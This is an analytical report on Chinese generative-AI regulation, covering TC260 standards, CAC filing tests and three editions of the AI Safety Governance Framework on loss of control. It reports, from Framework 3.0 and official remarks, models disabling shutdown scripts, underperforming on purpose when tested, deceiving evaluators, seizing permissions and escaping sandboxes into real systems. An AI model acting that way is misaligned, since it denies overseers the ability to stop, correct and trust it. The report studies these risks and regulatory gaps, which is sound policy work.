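TC260-003 had the same pass marks, but it required one sample of answers to be checked by keywords and another by a classification model (software that sorts text into categories). The final standard combines these two checks into one software check.

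Human reviewers accept 934 of Heron's 1,000 answers and the software accepts 921, both above the required 900. Heron also refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse, where the minimum is 285. But it refuses 18 of the 300 questions it should answer, and the limit is 15. The engineers therefore make the model less cautious and test it again. It now refuses only 12 of the questions it should answer, but it also refuses fewer of the forbidden ones, 286, just one above the minimum. Most of the work before a filing probably consists of adjustments like this, since making a model more willing to answer tends to affect both refusal counts.

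The 90% mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filter removes or replaces an answer. It is also an average over all the risks, so a model can reach it while always giving unacceptable answers on one banned subject. Suppose such a model behaves perfectly on everything else. If the main bank has the minimum of 50 questions on that subject, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them, and the model is allowed to fail 100. If the refusal bank has the minimum of 20, a sample of 300 would contain about 12, and the model is allowed to answer 15. The model would usually pass both tests, but officials who tried it themselves would surely notice the problem, which is one reason their own testing matters.

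The figures are also not equally binding. In TC260-003, the pass rates were requirements, but the question bank sizes were recommendations that could not affect the overall result. In the national standard, only the 90% mark for answers is in the main text. The refusal rates, bank sizes and marks for training data are in an appendix headed "for reference", but a company that expects an official to check them has little reason to treat them as optional.

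In these tests, a person or a program asks the model questions and marks each answer. Nobody gives the model tools, a goal or a long task, or tries to shut it down. This matters for loss of control because a model that would disable its own shutdown script could score 100% without ever having the opportunity to do so.

Beyond its content rules, the national standard requires some ordinary cybersecurity measures, which would help against a model that acts against instructions only incidentally. The company must regularly check the model for backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour), keep the computers that train the model separate from those that run it, and have emergency measures ready. Separate computers could make it harder for a model in use to tamper with its own training, but the standard's stated purpose for the separation is to prevent data leaks and improper access, and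 the assessor checks only that the separation exists.

### The warning about deception and self-replication

TC260-003 did contain one sentence about loss of control, in its general provisions. It told service providers to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI and to "exercise caution toward AI that may have the ability to deceive humans", copy itself or modify itself. It also warned about using AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

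This warning was in Chapter 4, but the assessment covered only Chapters 5 to 8, so no company had to report what it had done about self-replication, and no reviewer had a result to check. The warning was about control and addressed an identifiable party, but there was no way to enforce it.

TC260 published a draft national standard without the warning on 17 May 2024, eleven weeks after TC260-003. In the draft, as translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), Chapter 4 had become an overview of the document's purpose. The final standard of April 2025 has no general chapter, and neither its requirements nor its 31 risks include deception, self-replication or self-modification.

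Neither version explains the deletion. The drafters did not single out this sentence, since they made other cuts between February and May, including a ban on training with information that the authorities had blocked. They may have removed it because a national standard needs requirements that an assessor can check, and in early 2024 there was no agreed way to check whether a company had been cautious enough about self-replication. Or TC260 may have wanted to deal with the subject elsewhere, since it published the first edition of the Framework four months after the draft.

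The two explanations are compatible, and both are consistent with the committee still taking the risk seriously. The deletion took away no power that the authorities had been using, but it removed the only passage where a company preparing a filing would have read about the danger. That passage could also have been the basis for a later test. By April 2025 TC260 had published a document devoted to such risks, but it still left them out of the standard that reviewers apply.

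### What falls outside

Because Article 2 of the Generative AI Measures covers only services offered to the public in mainland China, three kinds of activity need no filing:

- research and training, however large the model;
- use inside an organisation, for example by a bank whose staff draft reports with it;
- services that a Chinese company offers only to customers abroad.

The humanlike measures are similarly limited in scope. Latham & Watkins thinks they probably do not cover internal use and research, and probably do not cover foreign providers either, because the text does not mention such providers.

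A company that plans to launch a model publicly has to prepare for the assessment before launch. Heron's developers had to record their data sources and train their labellers before anyone outside could use the model, because the assessment would later cover that work. If the company cancelled the launch and kept the model for its own engineers, it would no longer have to prepare for the assessment.

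The Measures do not mention open weights, the downloadable files that let anyone run a model on their own computers. Publishing these files does not seem to count as a service under Article 2, because they generate nothing until somebody runs them. But a business that downloads the model and offers the public a chatbot based on it becomes a provider and has to file.

The deep synthesis provisions are less clear, because they also require the supplier of a service's underlying model to file. They leave open whether a laboratory becomes a supplier by posting model files that others then use.

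TC260-003 indirectly addressed part of this problem. A provider that built its service on someone else's foundation model (a large general-purpose model) had to use one already filed with the authorities, so developers who wanted Chinese businesses to use their model had a reason to file it. The May 2024 draft and the final standard omit this requirement, although the registration procedure is still open only to apps that call a filed model. Many Chinese laboratories that publish weights, including DeepSeek, also run public chatbots and must file those. The review then tests the model as the basis of a service in China, not what other people might do with the weights after removing the safeguards.

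### Filings and enforcement in 2026

By 31 October 2026, the CAC had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services, and its local offices had registered 955 apps or functions. At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 filings and 435 registrations, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC therefore completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 in all of 2025.

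Registrations are growing faster. TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) ("988 generative AI services filed by 30 June") reported that local offices registered 68 apps in May and June. They registered 133 in July and August and 224 in September and October. Apps built on models that the CAC has already seen therefore make up a growing share of what the system handles.

Seven of the 124 services filed in July and August are a new kind of product that runs on the phone itself, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) ("124 generative AI services newly filed in July and August"). An on-device model is harder to supervise, because the provider cannot see every answer or correct the model while the phone is offline. For such models, the national standard requires the provider to build a content filter into the device, keep safety logs there, and send new keywords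 and security patches when the phone reconnects. These updates give the provider a way to correct a model it has handed over, but the standard mentions patches in connection with security flaws.

Only one of the 133 services filed in September and October, the first two full months after the measures took effect, offers humanlike interaction. That is a low number given how popular companion apps had become. Companies may still have been preparing their reports, or may have dropped the function, as Doubao and Qwen did.

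It is harder to tell how strict the authorities are. The CAC's notices count the services that completed filing but not the applications that officials refused, sent back or left waiting, so nobody can calculate a pass rate from them. The notices also don't report any fines. The best-documented effect of the service rules in 2026 is that two of the country's largest AI companies withdrew custom agents before the new measures were in force.

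CSET doubts that the authorities can fully enforce the stricter parts of the national standard, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. The duty to repeat the assessment after an important update is probably the hardest to enforce, because a company that updates its model every few weeks decides for itself which updates are important and carries out the repeat assessment in-house.

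## What did the 2024 Framework say about AI escaping human control?

TC260 released the first edition of the Framework on 9 September 2024. The document deals with AI escaping human control in one sentence, at the end of a list of 26 risks.

### Who wrote it and why

TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration, the state body for national standards, and Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024) introduced it that way. Sheehan and Singer place it under the CAC, which is closer to how it works in practice. TC260 led the drafting and gathered input from across the AI community, according to Geopolitechs, while the CAC organised the release during China's annual Cybersecurity Week. MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024) reports that Gao Lin, who headed the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, called the Framework one of the year's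 "landmark achievements" in AI governance.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) opens by stating that its purpose is to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic statement China launched in October 2023. The Initiative urges countries to keep improving the safety, reliability, controllability and fairness of AI. The Framework's principles include a similar list, but with "transparent" in place of controllability. This difference may be an accident of drafting, but when Gao explained which of the Initiative's ideas the Framework had developed, he named graded classification, agile governance and shared governance, and MLex does not report him mentioning human control.

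Sheehan and Singer think the Framework is mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers, partly because the first edition led to new standards in China. However, its purpose suggests a document for foreign readers, and TC260 published an official English text with the Chinese one. If Sheehan and Singer are right, the Framework's risk list is more likely to lead to rules than a diplomatic text would be.

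### How it is organised

The first edition divides AI risks into two groups of thirteen risks each. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology. Six concern models and algorithms, four concern data, and three concern the surrounding systems, such as computing infrastructure. Application risks come from how people use AI. TC260 sorts these into five cyberspace risks, three real-world risks, two cognitive risks (such as propaganda) and three ethical risks.

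After the risks, the Framework lists 21 technical countermeasures, ten governance measures and 35 guidelines. The guidelines are for developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public. A table at the end matches each risk to technical and governance measures but leaves out the guidelines.

The list is broad partly because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. China Daily (2024) called the document the "AI Security Governance Framework". The list therefore includes fake faces that fool recognition software and foreign export restrictions on chips alongside an AI that seeks power.

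### The sentence on control

The Framework lists "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" last among its ethical risks, after discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. The China Media Project, a research group, translated the passage from Chinese in the week of the Framework's release. Its translation differs from TC260's official English version.

| Element | Official English | China Media Project's translation |
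|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | "there is a risk of" | "it is not ruled out that" |
| Resources | "autonomously acquiring external resources" | "independently acquire external resources" |
| Copying | "conducting self-replication" | "reproduce itself" |
| Self-awareness | "become self-aware" | "generate self-awareness" |
| Power | "seeking for external power" | "seek external power" |
| Control | "attempting to seize control from humans" | "seeking to compete with humans for control" |

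The Chinese wording is more cautious than the official English. Its opening phrase, *bu paichu* (不排除, "not ruled out"), leaves the possibility open without predicting it, while the English states that the risk exists. The English also uses "seize" where the Chinese uses the weaker "compete for". In the Chinese, the first four developments might lead to the fifth, a contest for control, but the English lists all five side by side. The clumsy grammar of the English suggests a hurried translation rather than a plan to alarm foreigners, but anyone who read only the English received a firmer warning than Chinese readers did.

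Some of the five elements are much easier to test than others. A laboratory can check whether a model obtains computing power or money without permission, and whether it can start a working copy of itself on another machine. Copying matters for control because stopping one copy leaves the others running. Seeking power is vaguer because TC260 did not explain how to distinguish it from using the access a task requires. Self-awareness, which the passage also does not define, concerns the machine's inner state and is even harder to test.

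The passage does not mention an AI that deceives its developers or resists shutdown. TC260's own warning of February 2024 had covered AI that deceives people, copies itself or modifies itself, but the passage includes only copying. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, Xinhua had also published an article in July 2024 about AI agents deceiving people, subverting safety measures and escaping control. The drafters therefore had more concrete descriptions available, but they described the gravest case and left out the resistance to correction that might come before it.

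The official English text uses the phrase "loss of control" under real-world risks, where it refers to systems such as self-driving cars and diagnostic tools failing because of improper use or an outside attack. A reader who searches for the phrase will find this passage and miss the one about AI competing with people for power.

### Which measures answer the risk

The closing table in TC260's Framework lists one technical measure for the risk of uncontrollable AI. Under this measure, AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments, critical infrastructure and public health, should have efficient emergency management and control measures. The table lists the same measure for the risk that AI will challenge the traditional social order.

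Emergency measures could include a way to shut a system down, although TC260 did not mention one. The measures apply according to where a system is used, so they would cover simple software in a power station but not a far more capable model in a research laboratory. They would also work only if people could still use the emergency controls, which an AI competing with them for control might prevent.

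The table adds five governance measures: graded management of AI applications, traceability of AI services, training of safety specialists, public education combined with industry self-regulation, and international cooperation. These five apply to all thirteen application risks, so none is specific to loss of control.

The most promising idea is in the proposal for graded management, which calls for registering AI systems that exceed a certain threshold of "computing and reasoning capacities" or are used in certain industries, and for safety protection from the design and research stages onwards. Unlike the CAC's public opinion test, a capability threshold could apply to a laboratory that never launches anything. However, TC260 set no threshold and did not explain how to measure reasoning. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), treats the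 idea as a proposal for future regulation.

Several other measures in the Framework would help more than the emergency controls, but the table does not connect them to loss of control. One, listed under model and algorithm risks, calls for research into explaining AI decisions and correcting errors, so that unintended decisions do not cause harm. Another, listed under system risks, calls for incident reporting, emergency plans and drills. If TC260 had classified loss of control as an inherent risk, measures like these might have applied to it.

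The Framework's guidelines also say that developers should find reliable alignment algorithms (methods for making a model's behaviour match human values), test models in sandboxes and be able to return commercial products to earlier versions. Users in key sectors should keep AI "subject to human control" and be ready to switch quickly to manual methods after an accident.

### The contrast with content and data

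The table shows a clear difference between loss of control and some of the content and data risks, though not all of them.

| Risk | Matching technical measures | Matching governance measures |
|---|---|---|
| Improper content and poisoning in training data | Five, including filtering false data and excluding sensitive data about weapons | Better rules on data security and personal information |
| Cognitive warfare | Three, including research into detecting AI-generated content | The five shared measures |
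| Harmful or false content in what AI produces | One: protecting the running model from interference | The five shared measures |
| AI becoming uncontrollable | One: emergency controls in key sectors | The five shared measures |

The table also lists only one technical measure for harmful output, and it is rather general. Parts of the table are carelessly drafted. For failures of systems such as self-driving cars, the only technical measure listed is meant to prevent the manufacture of weapons, by tracing how customers use AI. The short row on loss of control is therefore weak evidence of what the drafters thought about that risk.

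The regulatory backing for the measures matters more than their number. By September 2024, TC260 had already set pass marks for training data and chatbot answers, and the CAC was using them in its reviews. The Framework also called for rules on visible and hidden labels for AI-generated content, and the CAC published draft rules five days later. AI Safety in China covered the draft in the same issue as the Framework and reported nothing comparable on uncontrollable AI.

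### The three-part test

This table applies the three-part test to the warning and to the four measures that come closest to a duty about control.

| Passage | Identifiable party? | Enforceable? | About control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about uncontrollable AI | No | No | Yes |
| Emergency controls in key sectors | Partly: developers, providers and users share the task | No | Partly: they would also cover ordinary failures |
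| Registration above a capability threshold | Not until the state sets the threshold | No | Partly: it concerns safety in general |
| Reliable alignment algorithms | Yes: developers | No | Partly: the aim is to contain "value and ethical risks" |
| Human control in key sectors | Yes: users in those sectors | No | Yes |

Every passage fails the enforcement test because the Framework is not binding. The guideline on human control comes closest to passing, but it addresses the ministries, hospitals and infrastructure operators that use AI, not the company that trains the model. That company would be in the best position to notice early that the model was copying itself or gathering resources.

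### How readers received it

The newsletter AI Safety in China made the Framework one of its main news items and credited it with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks", or risks from the most advanced systems. It based this judgment on the Framework's warnings about biological weapons and cyberattacks as well as the sentence about control. It added that the technical measures largely lacked provisions aimed at these dangers.

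In July 2024 the Communist Party leadership called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", and the China Media Project expected the Framework to show what this might involve. But the group described the scenario of AI seizing control as a "final flourish on a lengthy list" and the whole document as a roadmap, or even a wishlist.

Other early accounts paid the passage little or no attention. Xinhua's English notice and MLex's report did not mention it. Liu's (2024) brief item for Bloomberg Law, *China Releases AI Safety Governance Framework to Prevent Risks*, highlighted the priority given to innovation and the protection of national sovereignty. DLA Piper listed the risk in a table but discussed training data at length. Lawyers and business reporters write for companies that want to know what they must now do, so they gave the passage little attention mainly because it created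 no new obligation, and their coverage is weak evidence of what officials intended.

Zhuang Rongwen, the CAC's director, gave better evidence of official priorities in an interview with Xinhua four weeks before the release. AI Safety in China reports that he promised standards for safety testing and emergency response. The misuse risks he named were leaks of personal information, fabricated information and violations of intellectual property. This supports the view that loss of control was a minor concern for the regulator in 2024. But TC260 did not have to mention the danger, and it wrote more about it in the next two editions. Those who saw the mention as a signal were therefore probably right that official interest was growing, even though the 2024 text gave developers no new duty to address the danger.

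## What did the 2025 and 2026 editions of the Framework change?

TC260 rewrote the Framework in September 2025 and again in September 2026. The 2025 edition made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. The 2026 edition added deceiving testers and refusing instructions to its list of defects in AI models. Developers have no legal duty to follow either edition.

### Framework 2.0: a new principle and a sudden leap

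The national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT/CC), another body under the CAC, organised the drafting of Framework 2.0, which came out on 15 September 2025. The acknowledgements list leading research laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, according to Sheehan and Singer.

In 2024 TC260 described AI escaping human control in a single sentence. The new edition made the subject a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", as The Straits Times reported. Such a principle does not require anyone to do anything specific, but people who draft standards can cite it when they propose a requirement about control.

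Version 2.0 also adds a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence to the scenario, before the AI gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power. If a model's abilities grow gradually, testers can watch it get better at, say, copying itself and tighten the limits on it in time. But after a sudden leap, the latest test results would describe a much weaker system, so the means of stopping it would have to be in place already.

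Sheehan and Singer found measures suited to such a case in version 2.0, where TC260 suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. In general, a circuit breaker halts a system automatically when it crosses a set limit, while a one-click control lets a person halt it at once. These are more specific than the 2024 emergency controls, though a model might disable them too.

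A new appendix on trustworthy AI puts loss of control first. It calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". This covers ordinary operation as well as emergencies. For example, a bank could have an employee approve every large payment that an AI proposes.

Version 2.0 also uses "loss of control" in a different sense. TC260 warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The danger is that terrorists might learn how to build such weapons from an AI that does exactly what they ask. The developer's ability to shut the AI off would help only if the developer noticed this misuse.

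### Risk grading and lifecycle guidance

The first edition sorted AI risks by kind but did not rank their severity. DLA Piper contrasted this with the four risk levels in the European Union's AI Act. Framework 2.0 introduced grading based on how intelligent a system is, what it is for, and how widely people use it. The drafters wanted regulators in each sector to adapt the scheme to their field. Sheehan and Singer found the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". TC260 kept essentially the same factors in 3.0 and added, in principle 1.2, that countermeasures should match the grade.

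The intelligence factor matters most for loss of control. Suppose a laboratory trains a very capable model and lets only its own 200 researchers use it. The CAC's public opinion test does not apply, but under the grading scheme the model would rate high on intelligence and low on scale. Its final grade would depend on how a regulator combined the two ratings, and a regulator that gave much weight to the number of users could still grade it as a minor risk. The registration threshold that TC260 floated in 2024 did not depend on the number of users.

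Framework 2.0 also reorganised the practical advice. Geopolitechs describes the change as one from a "declaration" to an "instruction manual", with more than thirty measures across four stages:

- research and development, where a developer should be able to return to an earlier version of a model;
- deployment, where a company should check third-party tools for vulnerabilities;
- operation, where it should keep logs and watermark what the system produces;
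- use, where people should avoid entering sensitive data or relying on the system too much.

This contrast is somewhat overstated, since the 2024 edition already had about as many guidelines, including one on returning to earlier versions. The main difference is that TC260 arranged its advice by stage of work rather than by reader, which makes it easier for a company to see what to do before moving to the next stage.

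Being able to return to an earlier version is the most useful of these examples for control. If an updated model starts ignoring instructions, its developer can restore the old one. But this works only while the developer runs the model itself, because it cannot recall other people's copies once it has published the weights. According to Sheehan and Singer, Framework 2.0 was the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open-weight models, but they found its response unsatisfying. TC260 proposed only better assessment of how security flaws spread from these models to products built on them.

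### How experts read the second edition

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote a commentary on 2.0 for the CAC's website. According to China Daily, Wang thought the core aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control, and called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance. Wang saw the Framework as protecting national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. The Straits Times quoted a commentary from the CAC's website, apparently Wang's, that mentions a possible "AI breaking loose" scenario.

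Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, also ranked the extreme risks among the most important updates. In Hong's view, version 2.0 made existential risks a policy consideration, including the risk of AI developing uncontrollable behaviour.

The CAC's decision to publish Wang's commentary shows that it was comfortable with talk of human survival on its website, but is much weaker evidence of what it planned to require. Sheehan and Singer treat explainers like Hong's as a useful but imperfect guide to later regulation. They note that 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks without showing which ones the party prioritizes, and they expect control of political content to remain the top priority. But they see the extra technical detail as a sign that Beijing "may be giving real weight" to safety language that had been mostly symbolic.

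That detail depends on reliable tests. Framework 2.0 calls for a system of AI safety assessment, and Sheehan and Singer think China is betting that standards and evaluations will let it avoid burdensome new regulation. In October 2025, they judged that the science of measuring AI risks was immature everywhere and that China lagged behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks.

### The CAC's warning of September 2026

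On 1 September 2026, two weeks before the third edition came out, Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five security challenges from AI at a press conference. The second was that a jump in models' abilities had upset established approaches to security and that an extreme risk of loss of control was emerging. 光明网 reported the remarks in *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) ("CAC: AI currently faces five main security challenges").

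Wang Lihong based this on recent events. Several large technology companies had disclosed incidents of models getting out of control, and agents had bypassed sandboxes during safety evaluations and attacked real systems outside the test. Wang named no company or model.

This statement is almost certainly the basis for the headline "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks" in the 10 September issue of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Wang Lihong's fourth challenge included AI making it easier to enter ethically risky fields such as biology and genetics. The American think tank SCSP (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, attributes the two warnings to the CAC's latest governance framework, but the report it cites is about this press conference.

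In 2026 a deputy head of the bureau said loss of control had begun to appear in tests. This is a considerable change from 2024, when press coverage of the bureau head's remarks presenting the first Framework did not mention human control. But the deputy head announced no new duty for developers, and ended the list of challenges by complaining that some countries invent test reports to smear other countries' models. That complaint is in tension with the second challenge, because the CAC's evidence on escaping agents also comes from reports by companies and testers.

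### Framework 3.0: the preface and principles

TC260 published Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"), the drafters included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology support centre, and other institutes and companies.

In the preface, TC260 describes a year in which AI moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. It says AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then do the same. TC260 asks whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed what people can foresee and control, and calls for vigilance. Such self-improvement could explain the "leap" described in 2.0. The preface gives no examples, so it is unclear which systems the drafters had in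 mind.

Principle 1.5 of the 2026 edition keeps the title of the 2025 principle and lists agents' loss of behavioural control, already a present problem, as a prominent risk. It calls for a system of laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. A law could give the CAC the basis it needs for a binding rule on control, but the principle does not specify who should draft it or what it should require of developers.

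In the general statement that introduces the principles, TC260 also calls for research into agreed norms on catastrophic AI risks, and in the same sentence calls innovation the first priority. In Principle 1.1, it tries to reconcile the two aims by giving new products room for trial and error in regulatory "sandboxes" while promising prompt action on risks to human survival. These sandboxes are supervised trials of new products, not the sealed test environments from which models have escaped.

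### Loss of control as a defect of today's models

The most important change in 3.0 is in section 2.1.1, on the safety of models themselves. The section lists made-up answers, unreliable safety mechanisms, attacks through malicious input and, in item (d), behaviour that departs from what people expect. A model pursuing a task may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get round safety protections. It may also deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions.

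Obtaining outside resources was the first step in the 2024 scenario about the future, but TC260 now lists it among the things a model may do during ordinary work. TC260 also brings back deception, which the first Framework's passage on control did not mention.

A box below the list cites industry reports of three kinds of behaviour:

1. After users ordered a service to shut down, some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the task.
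2. Some models that detected a test deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done, in order to get a more favourable result.
3. To raise their test scores, models used flaws in the test environment to break out of isolation and intrude into real outside systems.

TC260 does not name the reports, the models or the companies. The third behaviour resembles a July 2026 incident, mentioned by The Straits Times, in which escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Without the names, nobody can check how the testers set up the other cases. For example, it matters whether a model that disabled its shutdown script had first been told to finish the task no matter what. The box shows that such behaviour has occurred, but not how often.

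Item (d) now groups loss of control with model defects, which makes the developer the obvious party to look for it and try to fix it. In 2024, TC260 had classed it as an ethical risk, separate from most of the measures that might have changed how a model behaves.

A standard also becomes easier to write. A laboratory can order a model to stop a hundred times and count how often it stops, but it cannot test whether humanity will keep control of AI in 2040. The current filing standard sets pass marks for a chatbot's answers but not for whether it stops on command. Item (d) gives the standard's drafters a description to start from.

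The box also exposes a problem with this approach. Much of China's AI regulation relies on tests, and a model that detects a test can behave well until the test ends. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations. A high score on a shutdown test would therefore be weaker evidence than one on a test of medical knowledge, because a model can hide that it would resist shutdown more easily than it can fake knowledge it lacks.

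### Agents, robots and the distant risk

Loss of control now appears in several other parts of the risk list. Framework 3.0 gives agents their own category among the risks of applying AI, covering badly managed permissions, misread intentions, hijacked tools and corrupted memory. In an interview carried by 华侨网, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that what agents do in virtual space can now affect the physical world.

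Robots have a separate category, which includes the risk that one machine in a warehouse, or one vehicle in a driverless group, gets out of control and the failure spreads to the others. The Chinese term here is also *shikong*, though the cause may be only a faulty communication protocol.

Another item concerns cyberattacks that no person ordered. An agent given a legitimate task may exceed its limits, then plan and carry out an attack on an information system by itself. TC260 says that in a serious case this could cause a large security incident without warning. Ordinary rules against hacking are written for attacks that somebody intended, but here the user may have asked only for a routine job.

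TC260 also kept the gravest case, AI escaping human control. The introduction to the risk list includes it among the "derivative" risks, which arise from AI's effects on society, the environment and ethics. (The English contents page calls this group "secondary" in one place and "derivative" in another.) Version 3.0 therefore roughly separates the three grades of loss of control: agents that exceed their permissions are an application risk, models that resist correction are an inherent risk, and humanity's loss of control is a derivative risk.

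In the Chinese text, the technical safeguards against inherent and application risks take up about five pages, and those against all derivative risks take up about one. Page counts are a crude measure, but the difference suggests that the drafters had more to offer on the first two groups. That would be expected, since engineers know more about restricting an agent's permissions than about keeping a society in control of AI.

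### What the third edition asks of developers

Principle 1.3 calls for clear safety responsibilities for model developers, service providers and users. The guidelines in section 5 again follow four stages: developing models and algorithms, building and deploying applications, running them, and using them. The part for users is the longest, at about four pages, compared with about two for model developers.

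According to a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, carried by 央广网 as *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What Framework 3.0 focuses on"), this means companies should build safety requirements into every step from design and development to launch, operation and withdrawal. They should also have internal management systems and emergency procedures that let them find, trace and deal with problems. Government departments are to concentrate on rules, standards, monitoring and assessment.

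Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, told CCTV that testing should continue throughout this process and change as the technology does. Li described three layers of checks: a company's self-assessment, third-party verification, and repeat checks and spot checks by regulators. For the behaviour in item (d), continued testing would mean checking whether a model still obeys a stop command after an update, as well as before launch. Outside checks would help if a company overlooked bad results, but they would help less if a model behaved differently whenever anyone tested it, unless somebody also monitored it in normal use.

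The same CCTV report suggests that the tests are not ready. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said regular specialist testing was urgently needed for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Guardrails are relevant to control, but Wang did not mention tests for deception or resistance to shutdown.

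The Framework's lifecycle guidance is still hard to apply to open-source models. In version 3.0, TC260 accepts that people can remove or weaken the safety mechanisms of such a model, and that its developer cannot repair every copy at once. The developer could follow every earlier step of the guidance and still have no way to carry out the last step, withdrawal. TC260 also criticises closed models, because outsiders can hardly audit safety mechanisms that one company designs alone.

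### The three editions compared

| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where loss of control appears | Last of the ethical risks | A governance principle, a future scenario and the start of an appendix on trustworthy AI | The same principle, plus model defects, agent and cyberattack risks, and derivative risks |
| How TC260 describes it | A future AI might gather resources, copy itself and compete with people for control | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Models may deceive testers, hide abilities and refuse instructions; AI may also escape human control altogether |
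| Evidence | None | A forecast | Industry reports of behaviour in tests and in use |
| Main measures | Emergency controls in key sectors | Circuit breakers, one-click control, final human authority | Laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response; safety requirements at every stage |
| Who should act | Developers, providers, users in key sectors and the public | Whoever carries out each stage, from development to use | Model developers, service providers and users, by stage |
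| Risk grading | None | By intelligence, purpose and scale | Essentially the same factors, with measures to match the grade |
| Legal force | None | None | None |

### Legal status

Both later editions are technical documents that set out recommendations. Sheehan and Singer state that 2.0 is not a binding regulatory document. Version 3.0 is meant to build consensus and improve the ability to prevent risks, according to the official release notice. The day after the release, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the document "made suggestions" on technical and governance measures, Yicai reported.

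Some media coverage makes 3.0 sound more binding than it is. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) credits it to "the Chinese government", although a standards committee, TC260, issued it. The presenter of the CCTV interview with Wen called it a guiding document and not a mandatory law, but later said it specified prohibited conduct and drew red lines for the use of open-source models. TC260 can advise companies against such conduct, but a company that ignores the advice breaks the law only if another rule forbids the conduct.

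Under the three-part test, the later editions come closer to being a rule than the first did. Their guidance addresses model developers, and some of it is clearly about control. But they lack enforcement, since no authority can fine a developer or block a product solely because its model falls under item (d).

Other bodies could give parts of the text that force by turning them into standards. Tang Ning, of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, told CCTV that trade bodies could bring users and security firms together to write group standards, which might then develop into industry and national standards. This work had begun on the parts of 3.0 that concern agents before the document came out, when the state approved the project for a mandatory standard in July.

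## Does loss of control, as these documents describe it, require a machine with a mind?

Loss of control, as these documents describe it, mostly does not require a machine with a mind. The behaviour TC260 listed in 2026, such as disabling a shutdown script to finish a task, requires only that a system pursue a goal and be able to get round obstacles. TC260's 2024 wording, about an AI that might "become self-aware" and seek power, does sound like a claim about a mind. The difference matters to regulators because an inspector can check whether a model obeyed a stop command, but there is no agreed test for consciousness.

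### Tool or agent

The service rules treat AI as a tool. If a company's chatbot produces banned text, the company must remove the text and correct the model, whatever the chatbot was "trying" to do. The 2024 scenario describes AI acting for itself and mentions no provider or user. Chinese officials seem more comfortable with the view of AI as a tool. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reports that they largely see AI as powerful but governable, while the American debate focuses on whether it could threaten humanity.

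TC260 used both pictures in the sentence that opens the risk list of Framework 3.0, where it described AI in three ways and derived a different group of risks from each.

| AI described as | Risks that follow | Example involving control |
|---|---|---|
| The latest product of information technology | Inherent: technical defects and weaknesses | A model refuses a user's instructions |
| A technical tool that raises productivity | Application: misuse, abuse and malicious use | An agent exceeds its permissions |
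| A technical science that simulates, extends and expands human intelligence | Derivative: effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics | AI escapes human control |

TC260 links escape from human control to the description of AI as a science of intelligence, which comes closest to saying that a machine has a mind. But simulating intelligence means reproducing abilities such as planning, which a program might do without experiencing anything. The other risks in the group, such as damage to the environment, do not require a conscious machine. The 2025 edition introduced this group of risks, which all affect society as a whole, and China Daily's report on that edition described them as potential systemic risks.

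The drafters list resistance to shutdown alongside made-up answers and malicious inputs, as one more defect of information technology. This is better evidence of how they think, because they would be unlikely to classify it this way if they thought a machine needed a mind to resist.

The description of AI as a tool is more problematic. It leads TC260 to a group of risks from misuse, which requires a person who misuses the AI. But that group includes an agent that has a legitimate task, breaks the rules and "spontaneously" forms an intention to attack a network. Nobody has misused that agent, so the description does not fit this case.

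### The language of intention

The 2026 text uses the word "intention" (*yitu*, 意图), which implies a mind. TC260 also describes models that "actively" deceive evaluators and "strategically" perform worse when they detect a test. A critic could reasonably object that the drafters removed self-awareness from this part of the list but still described models as if they had minds.

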